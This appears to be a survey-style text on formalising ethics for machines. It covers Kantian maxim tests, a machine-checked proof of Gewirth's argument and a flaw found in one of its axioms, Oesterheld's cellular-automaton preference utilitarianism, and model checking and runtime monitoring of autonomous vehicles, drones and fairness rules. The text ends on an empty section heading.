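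Hooker and Kim rule out the narrow plan by requiring action plans to be as general as the agent's real reasons allow. If the driver would also use the siren to collect his children from day care, the appointment with his boss was not his real reason. The rule is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing what the driver would have done in other circumstances.

Singh considers a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. The maxim passes because so few people have that name. The system can't rule it out because it has no definition of morally relevant circumstances. Korsgaard's answer to the murderer at the door also depends on redescribing the act, since the lie becomes permissible only once it counts as lying to a liar. In another of Singh's examples, a man plans to marry the man he wants to share his life with, and the only circumstance in his maxim is that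 he is a man. The maxim seems to fail, because reproduction would stop if all men followed it. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is that he loves the man, and with that change the maxim passes. Choosing the second version requires knowing why people marry. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb for relevance, or learn to extract maxims from data.

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent this kind of tailoring, and replaces names with variables so that a maxim can't favour Karli in particular. But an author can still define predicates as narrowly as she likes. With B3 repaired, a false promise made to get money for one particular trip on one particular day would pass the test, because almost nobody else wants that. Olson also admits that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that describing it this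 way might make it permissible.

Testing a maxim under every true description doesn't remove the need to choose one. If the maxim had to pass under all of them, hardly any act would be permissible, and if passing under one were enough, hardly any would be forbidden. Hooker and Kim's rule picks out a single description, but it depends on the agent's real reasons. A programmer may be able to read a robot's reasons from its code, but somebody has to judge the reasons of a person, or of a machine that learned its behaviour from data. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that this judgement is itself partly moral.

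## Whole moral theories written out in full

The systems built on Kant's formula need a description of an act before they can judge it. Two other formalisations start from something more basic. A machine-checked version of Alan Gewirth's argument for human rights starts from the fact that somebody acts for a purpose, whatever it is. A version of utilitarianism starts from a physical world, before anyone has identified the people or acts in it.

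### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises it as follows. Every agent wants her actions to succeed, and success generally requires freedom and well-being, so she must claim rights to both. Her only reason is that she is an agent with purposes, so she must accept the same claim from every other agent. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), which requires agents to respect these rights in others as well as in themselves.

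Gewirth thought that an agent who denies the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) contradicts herself. If he was right, a specification needs no moral axiom, because morality follows from what it is to act. Most philosophers who have examined the argument doubt it, which makes it a good argument to test with a proof checker.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, worked from a summary by Gewirth's defender Deryck Beyleveld. They kept his numbering, which skips the minor steps:

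- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose E, which makes me a "prospective purposive agent".
- (2) E is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
- (5) I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
- (13) Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

### Truth from a speaker's point of view

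The word "I" matters in Gewirth's argument because he claimed that each agent must accept, from her own position, that she has rights, not that agents simply have them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller represented this with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. For example, "I am here now" is true a priori, since it is true whenever anybody says it, but it is not necessary, since the speaker could have been somewhere else.

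In the formal version, a context is a pair consisting of a speaker and a world. A sentence is a priori if, in every context, it is true at that context's world. The researchers added an operator for this, written Apriori(φ) below. Apriori(φ) is true at every world if φ is a priori, and at no world otherwise.

They combined these contexts with Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic and with quantifiers over individuals, purposes and properties, and embedded all of it in HOL. In the combined logic, ◇φ means that φ is possible in principle, and Open(φ) means that φ can still come about as things stand.

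### Gewirth's premises and the added ones

| Premise | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| I value what I act for | Acts(a, P) → Good(a, P) | Gewirth |
| If I value P and need M for it, having M is good for me | (Good(a, P) ∧ Needs(a, M, P)) → Good(a, M(a)) | Gewirth |
| I need freedom and well-being (FWB) for every purpose | Needs(a, FWB, P) | Gewirth |
| I might have FWB and might lack it | ◇FWB(a) and ◇¬FWB(a) | added |
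| Whoever is an agent is one a priori | Agent(a) → Apriori(Agent(a)) | added |
| Seeking the good | ◇φ → O(φ / Apriori(Good(a, φ))) | added |
| What ought to be ought to be open | Oφ → O(Open(φ)) | added |
| Somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ is not open | ∃b Interferes(b, φ) ↔ ¬Open(φ) | added |

A right is defined by other people's duties. Agent a has a right to FWB if it ought to be that nobody interferes with FWB(a).

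The researchers added the premise that FWB is contingent because, in Carmo and Jones's logic, there can be no duty to bring about what is impossible or guaranteed. The premise about openness sharpens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" by requiring that the possibility of doing one's duty be protected, which is close to Gewirth's own wording.

The premise about interference is the least natural. One half is reasonable, since successful interference with something prevents it. But the other half implies that somebody is interfering whenever there is a misfortune, even if it was an illness that put well-being out of patient 12's reach. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller required the premise to hold at every world because their tools could neither prove nor refute the argument when the premise was only a priori. In fact, a countermodel to that version of the argument needs only two worlds. The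 agent has FWB at the actual world and lacks it at the other, and nobody interferes with it at either. Non-interference is then guaranteed, so it is not a duty. A more plausible pair of premises would also be enough for the argument: interference prevents what it interferes with, and for every agent there is a possible situation in which somebody interferes with her FWB.

### What the software established

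The proof takes an arbitrary speaker and an arbitrary individual, a, and runs as follows:

1. a acts for purpose E (supposition)
2. E is good for a (from 1)
3. a needs FWB for every purpose (premise)
4. Some purpose is a priori good for a (from seeking the good and the possibility of FWB)
5. FWB is a priori good for a (from 3 and 4)
6. O(FWB(a) / Apriori(Good(a, FWB(a)))) (from seeking the good)
7. O(FWB(a)) (from 5 and 6, because FWB is contingent)
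8. O(Open(FWB(a))) (from 7)
9. O(nobody interferes with FWB(a)) (from 8)
10. a has a right to FWB (from 9, by definition)

According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, automated provers can prove each step, and an ordinary laptop verifies the whole argument in under a second. People chose the steps, although the provers suggested some of the intermediate ones. The paper describes the missing premises as minor issues in Gewirth's work that the software helped to reveal and fix.

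Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent. The model it found had one world before the researchers required FWB to be contingent. Afterwards the model needed two, one where the individual has FWB and one where she doesn't. The final model has one context and one individual, so nobody else's rights could clash with hers. Another model finder, Nunchaku, reported no model even for the underlying logic, but Nitpick found one.

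### A premise that proves too much

The proof doesn't need lines 1 and 2. No later step depends on anybody acting for a purpose, so the same steps give every individual in the model a right to FWB, whether or not that individual is an agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't discuss this fault. The record of cited premises exposed the same kind of fault in Singh's proof about lying.

The cause is the premise about seeking the good. In English it sounds cautious: if φ is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is a priori good for somebody. The researchers called it the weakest premise they could find for the purpose. But let φ be anything that could be true and could also be false:

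1. O(φ / Apriori(Good(a, φ))) (from seeking the good, because φ is possible)
2. Apriori(Good(a, φ)) is true at some world (from 1, because in this logic a duty and its condition must be true together somewhere)
3. Apriori(Good(a, φ)) is true at every world (from 2, because it is true at all worlds or none)
4. Oφ (from 1 and 3, because φ is contingent)

So everything possible is a priori good for everybody, and everything contingent ought to be the case. "Patient 12 lacks freedom and well-being" is contingent, so it ought to be true, and by the remaining premises patient 12 has a right that nobody interfere with this lack. Nitpick can't detect the problem because the axioms are consistent. Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't combine conflicting duties, so a duty that patient 12 have freedom and well-being can coexist with a duty that she lack them.

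The repair is to move the condition in front of the arrow:

(◇φ ∧ Apriori(Good(a, φ))) → O(φ / Apriori(Good(a, φ)))

This version applies only to what is already a priori good, so line 4 of the main proof needs another source, which Gewirth's premises can supply. If a is an agent, she is one a priori, so in every context she acts for some purpose. She values that purpose and needs FWB for it, so FWB is good for her in every context, which is line 5. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Individuals who aren't agents no longer get rights automatically, and a right to lack FWB no longer follows. The repaired proof appears to be valid, though it would have to be rerun in Isabelle, and it is closer to Gewirth's reasoning than the published one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) still have the original axiom in the February edition of their file.

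### From my needs to your duties

A critic can accept that a proof is valid and still reject its premises. The most disputed step in Gewirth's argument is from (4), that I must have freedom and well-being, to (5), that other people have a duty not to interfere with them. *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a Pomona College course handout, sets out his defence of this step. Suppose other people have no such duty. Then they may take away my freedom and well-being, so it is permissible that I not have them. This contradicts (4), which I have already accepted.

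There is a contradiction only if "must" and "permissible" belong to the same standard. I must have freedom and well-being for the sake of my own purposes. A thief can agree that her victim needs his money for his purposes and still deny that she ought to leave it alone.

The formal proof's notation has the same gap, although the proof doesn't use Gewirth's argument by contradiction. The obligation operator O in Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't indicate who has the obligation. In the embedding, duties come from a function that takes two sets of worlds, one for the condition and one for what is obligatory. "I ought to protect my freedom, given my purposes" and "it ought to be that I am free" therefore become the same formula. A critic who accepts the first statement and rejects the second can't express the disagreement in this language. A logic with a separate "ought" for each agent could express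 it. Benzmüller and colleagues mention logics of agency as future work, but warn that these can require infinite models.

Chitty (2023), in *Protagonist and subject in Gewirth's argument for human rights*, raises the related objection that the early, prudential part of the argument is valid only because the person who reasons is also the person she reasons about. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem to their file, showing that each agent must accept "every agent has a right to FWB" and not just "I have a right to FWB", as in the original. Its proof uses separate variables for the speaker and the person with the right, and every step still works. If Chitty is correct, the formal premises must include more than prudential claims.

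A critic can also deny that every purpose requires well-being. A hunger striker achieves her purpose by giving up some of her well-being. The formula Needs(a, FWB, P) makes no exception for her, because P ranges over all purposes, including the purpose of having no well-being.

### What a machine could do with the theorem

András Kornai proposed in 2014 that the PGC could limit what an artificial general intelligence does, because a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would be logically committed to respecting human rights. *Safety without alignment* (2023) builds on this proposal and describes the Isabelle proof as a clear path from mathematical problems to moral ones, but says that much of its own content is still a research plan.

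The fault described above would be serious for this purpose, because a machine that reasoned from the published axioms could derive a duty to bring about any contingent state of affairs, including ones that violate the rights in the theorem.

Repaired axioms would still give the machine little guidance. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the Isabelle file with the stronger theorem, includes some sample inferences. If X regards itself as an agent, then Y must also regard X as one and accept that nobody ought to interfere with X's FWB. But the file assumes that X regards itself as an agent. It has no axiom that would help a robot tell an agent from a mannequin, or which movements of its arm would count as interference.

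The theory also treats freedom and well-being as one property. If patient 12 refuses morphine, respecting her freedom reduces her well-being somewhat, and a robot needs a rule for which matters more. An author can't state that question with the single predicate FWB. Separate predicates would make it possible to state, but somebody would then have to write axioms for how the two rights limit each other.

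### Preferences in a world of cells

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to remove this reliance on undefined terms. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy everyone's preferences, added together, as far as possible. Economists have formalised similar views for decades, but they start with a list of agents, each with a known utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Oesterheld objected that the physical world contains no such list, so a formal theory has to define which objects count as agents and what they want.

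He used cellular automata as simple model worlds. A cellular automaton consists of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a rule that determines the next state of all the cells from the current one. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off. Oesterheld's definition is more general and doesn't require a grid:

- C is a countable set of cells and S a finite set of cell states.
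- A world state assigns a member of S to every cell.
- A function d takes each world state to the next.
- A history h gives the world state at every time step.
- A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states.

Structures are the only candidates for agents. A pattern that repairs itself is a structure, and so is an arbitrary scattering of cells. The theory therefore can't specify in advance which structures have preferences, and this has to be inferred from what they do.

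Suppose that we found a strange organism and wanted to know its goals. We might put it in various surroundings and see what it brings about. Oesterheld turned this into a problem of probability. A utility function u is a hypothesis about what a structure is for, and the structure is the evidence. There are no hidden "true intentions" in a physical world, so he replaced the question "what does this structure want?" with another. Suppose that some entity chose this structure to serve a goal, and that we know only which structure it chose. How likely is it that the goal was to maximise u? Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

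P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

str@i means the structure exists at time step i. P(u) is how plausible goal u is before we look at the structure, and P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure.

In an invented example, a small pattern sits next to a cell called the lamp and switches the lamp on whenever it goes off. There are only three possible goals, and 100 patterns that could occupy the space.

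| Possible goal | P(u) | P(str@i \| u) | Product | P(u \| str@i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp on | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| lamp off | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| indifferent | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.30 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0231. The pattern probably "wants" the lamp on, because few other patterns would serve that goal as well.

The formula also excludes some false preferences. Almost everything increases entropy, so somebody who wanted more entropy could have chosen almost any structure, and finding this one is weak evidence of that goal. Complicated goals tailored to fit a structure have a low prior probability, P(u). Oesterheld suggested using Ray Solomonoff's measure for P(u), which makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it.

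### Adding up the preferences

A structure's welfare in a history h is the average of the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

U(str@i) = Σ (over all u) P(u | str@i) · u(h)

If "lamp on" and "lamp off" each assign 1 to a history that satisfies them and 0 to any other, and indifference always assigns 0, the pattern's welfare is 0.69 when the lamp stays on and 0.004 when it stays off. The value of the whole history is the sum over every structure that ever exists in it:

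W(h) = Σ (over all times i) Σ (over all structures at i) U(str@i)

The moral principle is to maximise W. The theory uses no deontic operator and has no separate duties or rights. It also doesn't need a line between beings that count and things that don't, because it gives a meaningless structure a high probability only of being indifferent.

Adding up utilities involves moral choices that are easy to miss. Oesterheld pointed out that u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. He left this problem open and hoped that treating all structures alike when inferring their utility functions would be fair enough. The choice of zero point also matters. If utility functions take only values from 0 to 1, a range he considered promising, no structure's welfare is ever negative, so a life of constantly frustrated preferences can never count as worse than an indifferent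 stone. If negative values are allowed, somebody has to decide how bad a life must be for its welfare to count as negative.

### What a verdict would require

To compare two histories, a program would need to:

- know the state of every cell at every time step;
- go through every finite set of cells at each step;
- calculate, for each of these structures, the probability of every possible utility function;
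- evaluate each function on the whole history and add up the results.

This is impractical even for a small world. With 100 cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of cells at each time step. More computing power would not be enough, because no program can calculate Solomonoff's measure exactly. There is also a problem with P(str@i | u), which isn't fully defined because it depends on what a rational agent would choose, and decision theorists disagree about that.

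The sums may also have infinitely many terms. Some infinite series have a total that depends on the order of the terms, and others have no finite total. Oesterheld suggested subtracting one history's series from the other's, term by term, and checking whether the result is positive. This works for some pairs of histories, but he accepted that others may be incomparable.

For these reasons, he calls the formalisation "not immediately applicable", even to simulated worlds. Applying it to the real world would also require rewriting it in terms of actual physics and supplying complete information about every particle.

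He also worried that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Counting every set of cells makes this more likely. In a world of 100 cells, a 10-cell agent is part of 2⁹⁰ structures, and a 20-cell agent is part of 2⁸⁰. If a structure mostly keeps its inferred preferences when we add irrelevant cells, the smaller agent's preferences count about 1,000 times as often. A utilitarian who wanted people to matter more than simple agents such as thermostats would need to change the formula, perhaps by counting overlapping structures only once.

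### Where the informal part went

The two theories leave different things undefined.

| | Gewirth's argument in Isabelle | Preference utilitarianism in cells |
|---|---|---|
| Basic terms | individuals, purposes, "good", "needs", FWB, duty | cells, states, time steps, probability |
| Agents | whoever acts for a purpose | inferred from the behaviour of structures |
| Result | a checked theorem about rights | a definition of the value of a history |
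| Missing for a practical verdict | facts connecting the terms to real acts | exact probabilities and a feasible calculation |

In the Isabelle version, every inference is explicit, but the moral vocabulary has only the meaning the axioms give it. The symbol Good could have been called anything, and in the published version it applies to everything possible. A reader who sees the English word will probably assume the axioms specify much more about goodness than they do. Connecting the vocabulary to real acts would take many more axioms, each open to the same kind of mistake.

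Oesterheld's definition is written in terms of physical states, so nobody has to specify separately that patient 12 is an agent or that she doesn't want morphine. In principle, both follow from the arrangement of her atoms. But this precision makes the theory hard to test. The fault in the Gewirth proof was found because anyone can see which premises each line uses. Nobody can compute Oesterheld's formula, and he concedes that this makes it difficult to find out whether its verdicts would be acceptable.

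A cut-down version could be tested with a few dozen cells, a fixed number of time steps, a short list of possible goals and a simple rule for their probabilities. A computer could then check whether the smallest patterns dominate the total. But somebody would have to write the list of goals, so the results would depend partly on which goals that person thought of.

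## Checking autonomous vehicles and decision systems against ethical rules

Because nobody can compute a verdict from the state of every cell in a world, engineers who want to check a particular machine give a model checker a much coarser description, called a transition system. It has states, labels such as "dose due" that are true at some states, and steps from one state to another.

### One rule on a small system

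Suppose a ward robot fetches drugs from a cupboard that staff sometimes lock.

| State | Situation | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the robot waits | none | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | a dose falls due | due | 3 |
| 3 | the robot tries the cupboard | none | 4, or 2 if the cupboard is locked |
| 4 | the patient gets the dose | given | 1 |

The rule is that whenever a dose is due, the patient eventually gets one. In temporal logic, a modal logic of what holds over time, □ means "now and always from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later time":

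□(due → ◇given)

A run of the system breaks the rule if it passes through state 2 and never reaches state 4 afterwards. An endless run that avoids state 4 must return to some state it has already visited, so the checker deletes state 4 and looks for a loop reachable from state 2. It finds the loop 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, in which the robot keeps going back to a locked cupboard, and reports it as a counterexample. If the engineer changes the design so that the robot calls a nurse when the cupboard is locked, and the nurse gives the dose, the loop disappears and the rule holds. This result applies only to a ward where the nurse always comes, because the model leaves out the possibility that she doesn't come.

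Modal languages suit model checking because a transition system is already a possible-worlds model. Its states are the worlds and its steps form the accessibility relation, so the checker can evaluate a formula directly, without axioms about time.

Shea-Blymyer (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* that the operator □ can't replace "ought". Here, though, the checker only tests whether the system satisfies the rule and doesn't use the rule as a premise.

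### The least unethical plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) checked a BDI agent that may have only bad options. A BDI agent is a program that decides what to do by applying rules to explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), their system, ETHAN, was designed for emergencies, and they assumed that normal operation was already ethical. In an emergency, a planner proposed plans and listed the principles each one affected. ETHAN then ranked the plans using a policy for that situation.

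Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives the ordering. Somebody first ranks the ethical concerns, for example killing above stealing and stealing above lying. Plan P is then worse than plan Q if one of these conditions holds:

- P violates a concern and Q violates none;
- leaving out the concerns that both violate, the worst one P violates is more serious than the worst one Q violates;
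- those two are equally serious, but P violates more concerns than Q.

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft has three options.

| Plan | Concerns |
|---|---|
| turn left | damages the aircraft and airport equipment |
| turn right | damages the aircraft and may hit people |
| continue | may hit a manned aircraft |

The aircraft turns left. Turning left and turning right both damage the aircraft, so the choice between them is between damaging equipment and endangering people. Turning left violates more concerns than continuing, but under this ordering no amount of damaged property outweighs a danger to people. The ordering also does not account for probability, so a remote chance of a collision counts as much as a near-certain one. Dennis lists reasoning about risk among the questions still to explore.

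The researchers checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a program model checker. Most model checkers examine a model that somebody has written, but a program model checker examines all executions of the actual program, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that it doesn't slow the agent down because the checking is done beforehand. The properties AJPF checks are temporal formulas with extra operators such as "the agent believes".

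The program doesn't include the real world, so the researchers had to decide which inputs the checker should try. They did this in three ways.

| Kept fixed | Varied | Property checked |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the plans | every combination of violated concerns | the aircraft picks the least unethical plan |
| the plans and their consequences | which plans are available | the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available |
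| the plans and their consequences | whether each plan succeeds | the aircraft picks the least unethical plan |

The first approach is the most thorough, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three plans and four concerns give 16³ = 4,096. In all three approaches, the result is about what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner's output omits the fact that a field is full of people, the aircraft can land there without violating the property.

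The ordering has its own flaw when concerns can tie. Suppose injuring one person is as serious as injuring any other, and damage and delay are less serious.

| Plan | People injured | Lesser concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A | pilot, passenger | none |
| B | bystander | damage to the aircraft, damage to a hangar |
| C | pilot | damage to the aircraft, damage to a hangar, delayed flights |

Plan B is worse than plan A because their worst violations rank equally and B violates three concerns, while A violates two. Plan C is worse than B for the same reason, with four violations to B's three. But A is worse than C, because both injure the pilot and only A also injures the passenger. Every plan is worse than some other plan, so none is the least unethical. This problem can't arise if every concern has its own rank, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the policy as a total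 order on the principles. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, allow ties but count violations one level at a time, starting with the most serious. Their method eliminates A because it causes two injuries, then prefers B to C.

### A smart home that would not evacuate

In 2021, Dennis, Martin Mose Bentzen, Felix Lindner and Michael Fisher extended this work to machines whose ethical rules change with the context. In Dennis's account, an ethical reasoner takes a situation, an ethical encoding (such as a ranking or a table of values) and a set of actions, and returns the actions it recommends. A context specification ⟨φ, f⟩ pairs a formula φ about the situation with a function f that turns one encoding into another. For instance, φ might be "there is a fire" and f might raise the value of being able to see.

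The example is a smart home that applies two clauses of the doctrine of double effect, on net benefit and intended harm. Having the lights on and people leaving the house each have the value −1, while people being safe has the value 10. Being able to see has the value 0 or 2, depending on the context.

Suppose a fire starts at night, seeing is worth 0, and the home evaluates one action at a time. Switching on the lights has a total value of −1, because light alone gets nobody out, so the home may not do it. Evacuating people in the dark fails because they can't see. If the context raises the value of seeing to 2, the total for switching on the lights becomes +1, and the home may do it. Evacuation then has a total of +9, but the home may start it only if doing so doesn't count as intending that people leave, because leaving also has a negative value.

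An automated home that leaves everyone in the dark has still applied its ethical principle correctly, so it would pass a check that it always follows that principle. Dennis therefore recommends two further kinds of check. "Sanity" checks cover overriding safety concerns and legal limits, and scenario checks test whether the machine makes the expected choice in particular cases.

### Driving duties in a logic of agency

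ETHAN's language has no operator for "ought". In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) use a logic that has one, adding a richer language for time to Horty's logic of agency. They formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division that should prevent all accidents if every car follows them.

One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Let c mean "car a hits the car ahead". Two formal versions are:

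- ⊙a(¬c): a ought to see to it that it doesn't hit the car ahead;
- ⊙a(¬Δa(c)): a ought to see to it that it doesn't deliberately hit the car ahead.

In the second version, Δ applies only if a could have done otherwise. If a collision has become unavoidable, the first duty lapses, while the second remains but is trivially fulfilled. The second duty is also far more lenient, because a car that tailgates at high speed hasn't guaranteed a collision and so complies.

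Another rule is that drivers are given the right of way and may not take it. The obvious formula requires each car to see to it that it doesn't proceed or that everybody else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noticed that this goes wrong when a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, because it can then fulfil the duty only by making everybody else give way. They replaced the formula with "always, if a has not been granted the right of way, a does not proceed", where a is the car. But "if not granted, then doesn't proceed" is equivalent to "granted or doesn't proceed", so the same inference still gives a sliding car a duty to be granted the right of way. A rule against deliberately taking the right of way would avoid this, because a sliding car doesn't take it deliberately.

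Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also report an undesirable consequence of RSS, whose rules hold a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. A car that brakes repeatedly can make the driver behind it brake too, and a third car may then hit that driver. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In the logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so on this reading RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

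The criticism of RSS is fair, but the formal argument adds little to it. The premise about what RSS allows already contains the conclusion, apart from a double negation. The "sees to it that" operator is also too strong for the example, because it applies only if the car's action guarantees an accident. Braking doesn't guarantee one, since the driver behind may react in time.

### Which duties a car has

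To apply the logic to a real design, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the car as a transition system with a number, or weight, on each step. A function combines the weights along a run into the value of that run. If each weight is the time left before a collision, for instance, the value could be the smallest weight on the run. They then check a duty in three steps:

1. For each action the car could take now, find the highest and lowest value of any run that starts with it.
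2. Discard an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that starts with a remaining action satisfies the rule. If so, the car has the duty.

Suppose runs that start with yielding have values from 6 to 9, and runs that start with not yielding have values from 0 to 5. Not yielding is ruled out because even its best run is worse than the worst run that starts with yielding. If yielding always avoids a collision at the next moment, the car has a duty to avoid one. If a designer raises the top value for not yielding to 8, the car no longer has this duty, because the two ranges overlap and not yielding is no longer ruled out.

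The second step can miss duties that Horty's definition would impose. Suppose yielding is worth 5 if the other driver is polite and 2 if he is aggressive, while not yielding is worth 4 and 1. Yielding is better in both cases, so it dominates. But if the model treats the driver's behaviour as chance, the checker compares only the ranges 2 to 5 and 1 to 4, which overlap, so it keeps both actions.

Researchers tested the method on a published controller for merging onto a highway and leaving it. Because another driver could always hit the car, the controller had a duty to avoid collisions only in the state where it had given up trying to enter. The researchers then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car had a duty at the merge to avoid a collision at the next moment. With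 other weights, it lost this duty and was permitted to drive aggressively. In a third variant, a high weight on polite cruising removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

These results concern a car's duties, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that the car may still fail to fulfil them. The method is most useful for auditing weights, because it translates a table of numbers into duties a person can read. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) extends the method to agents that learn from rewards. One of its algorithms checks an agent's duties, and another modifies the agent's policy to meet them.

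### Fairness rules for two prediction systems

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, tested two systems that classify people: COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan approvals. Their language combines SDL with temporal operators and quantifiers, and they used an automated theorem prover instead of a model checker. Both systems failed some fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied other properties.

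The general theory includes these axioms:

- Ethical(x) → □Fair(x)
- ¬Fair(x) → Biased(x)
- Biased(x) → ¬Ethical(x)
- LearnsIteratively(x) → (◇¬Biased(x) in training ∧ ◇¬Biased(x) in deployment)

Another axiom requires an ethical system to be transparent, meaning that humans can understand its explanations. The theory distinguishes systems that explain their own predictions from those that need an external algorithm to explain them.

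The fairness axioms describe what an ethical system is like, using the predicate Ethical instead of deontic operators such as "ought" or "permitted". The last axiom is an optimistic assumption about engineering. Priya and Rao use it to derive the theorem that a system biased in training will eventually be free of bias in deployment if it keeps learning. However, retraining on skewed data could equally make the bias worse.

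Two other axioms don't match their English versions. One is meant to express that fairness in training doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment:

¬□(Fair in training → Fair in deployment)

In this logic □ means "always", so the formula implies that every system will at some time be fair in training and unfair in deployment. If being unfair in deployment makes a system unfair, the first axiom in the list then implies that no system is ethical.

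The other faulty axiom, that every action of a system follows the guidelines, is meant to apply only to *ethical* systems, but the printed formula omits that condition. A further axiom makes any action that follows the guidelines ethically required. Together, the two axioms imply that everything any AI system does is ethically required, including every prediction COMPAS makes.

### Labels and learned components

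All three cases depend on labels supplied by someone or something else. ETHAN relies on the planner to list the principles that a plan violates, and the highway controller's duties come from its weights. For the loan system, the label "fair" is in doubt. Priya and Rao define a system as fair if it doesn't consider sensitive attributes, but they add in a footnote that a system is also unfair if it discriminates through proxies. These criteria conflict for a loan program that ignores gender but relies on something closely correlated with it.

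In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) start with actions already classified as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and their program uses these to build the model to check. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the general problem with an assistant that puts emotional pressure on a user. If the description of the situation wrongly classifies this pressure as not manipulative, the reasoner can make a formally correct but inappropriate decision.

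Sometimes a check tests only the rules, not a system meant to follow them. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, formalised rules for software that infers people's mental health from their financial data. One rule forbids using a person's data without valid consent. They gave the rules to the solver Z3 as constraints that must hold, then checked whether various violations were possible. Z3 found that none were, but it could hardly have found otherwise, because the constraints already excluded them. This kind of check can reveal contradictions among the rules, but not whether a program breaks them. In the first model Z3 produced, nobody collected or used any data, but a separate test confirmed that the rules allow data collection when all the requirements are met. Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge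 that they still need to test real systems and data.

Learned components are also difficult to check, because a neural network has no written rules for a program model checker to examine. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends that a symbolic component, such as a BDI agent, make the high-level decisions. The checker can then verify those decisions, but they may still be based on a network's error, such as classifying an occupied field as empty. Alternatively, researchers can check a simplified model of the network's behaviour, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did for neural decision policies, but the result holds for the network only as far as the model matches it.

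*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a specialist workshop report, considers the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem. It says that symbolic methods are often easier to verify, while learned ones are typically easier to scale. Some neural networks can be verified directly, and one of the report's case studies did this for networks that interpret an underwater vehicle's sonar. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internals of large language models with current techniques. They propose instead specifying what surrounds the model, such as its tool calls, its memory operations and the safety-critical decisions it feeds into.

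### Watching the system while it runs

A run-time monitor compares a rule with what the system is doing. It doesn't need a model of the network or the ward, so it can catch errors in the assumptions behind an earlier proof, such as the assumption that a nurse will come. In a case study in the *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* report, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. In another study, a monitor checked the distance between a robot and a human in a simulated warehouse.

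A monitor checks only the current run, not every run of the model as a model checker does. The monitor also reads the same labels as the rest of the system, so if a sensor misses a person, both the robot and its monitor get the wrong labels. A monitor can never establish a breach of □(due → ◇given), because the dose might still come later, so the rule needs a deadline.

Drechsler and Plump suggest writing such rules in a style based on the Property Specification Language (PSL), which hardware engineers use. Their example is meant to require help within two steps of detecting a threat to life:

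always (life_threat_detected → next_a[1..2](assistance))

In standard PSL, however, next_a means "at all of these steps", while next_e means "at one of them". A robot that has finished helping after one step therefore violates the rule as written. The paper notes that the precise encoding depends on the version of PSL.

### Verification during development

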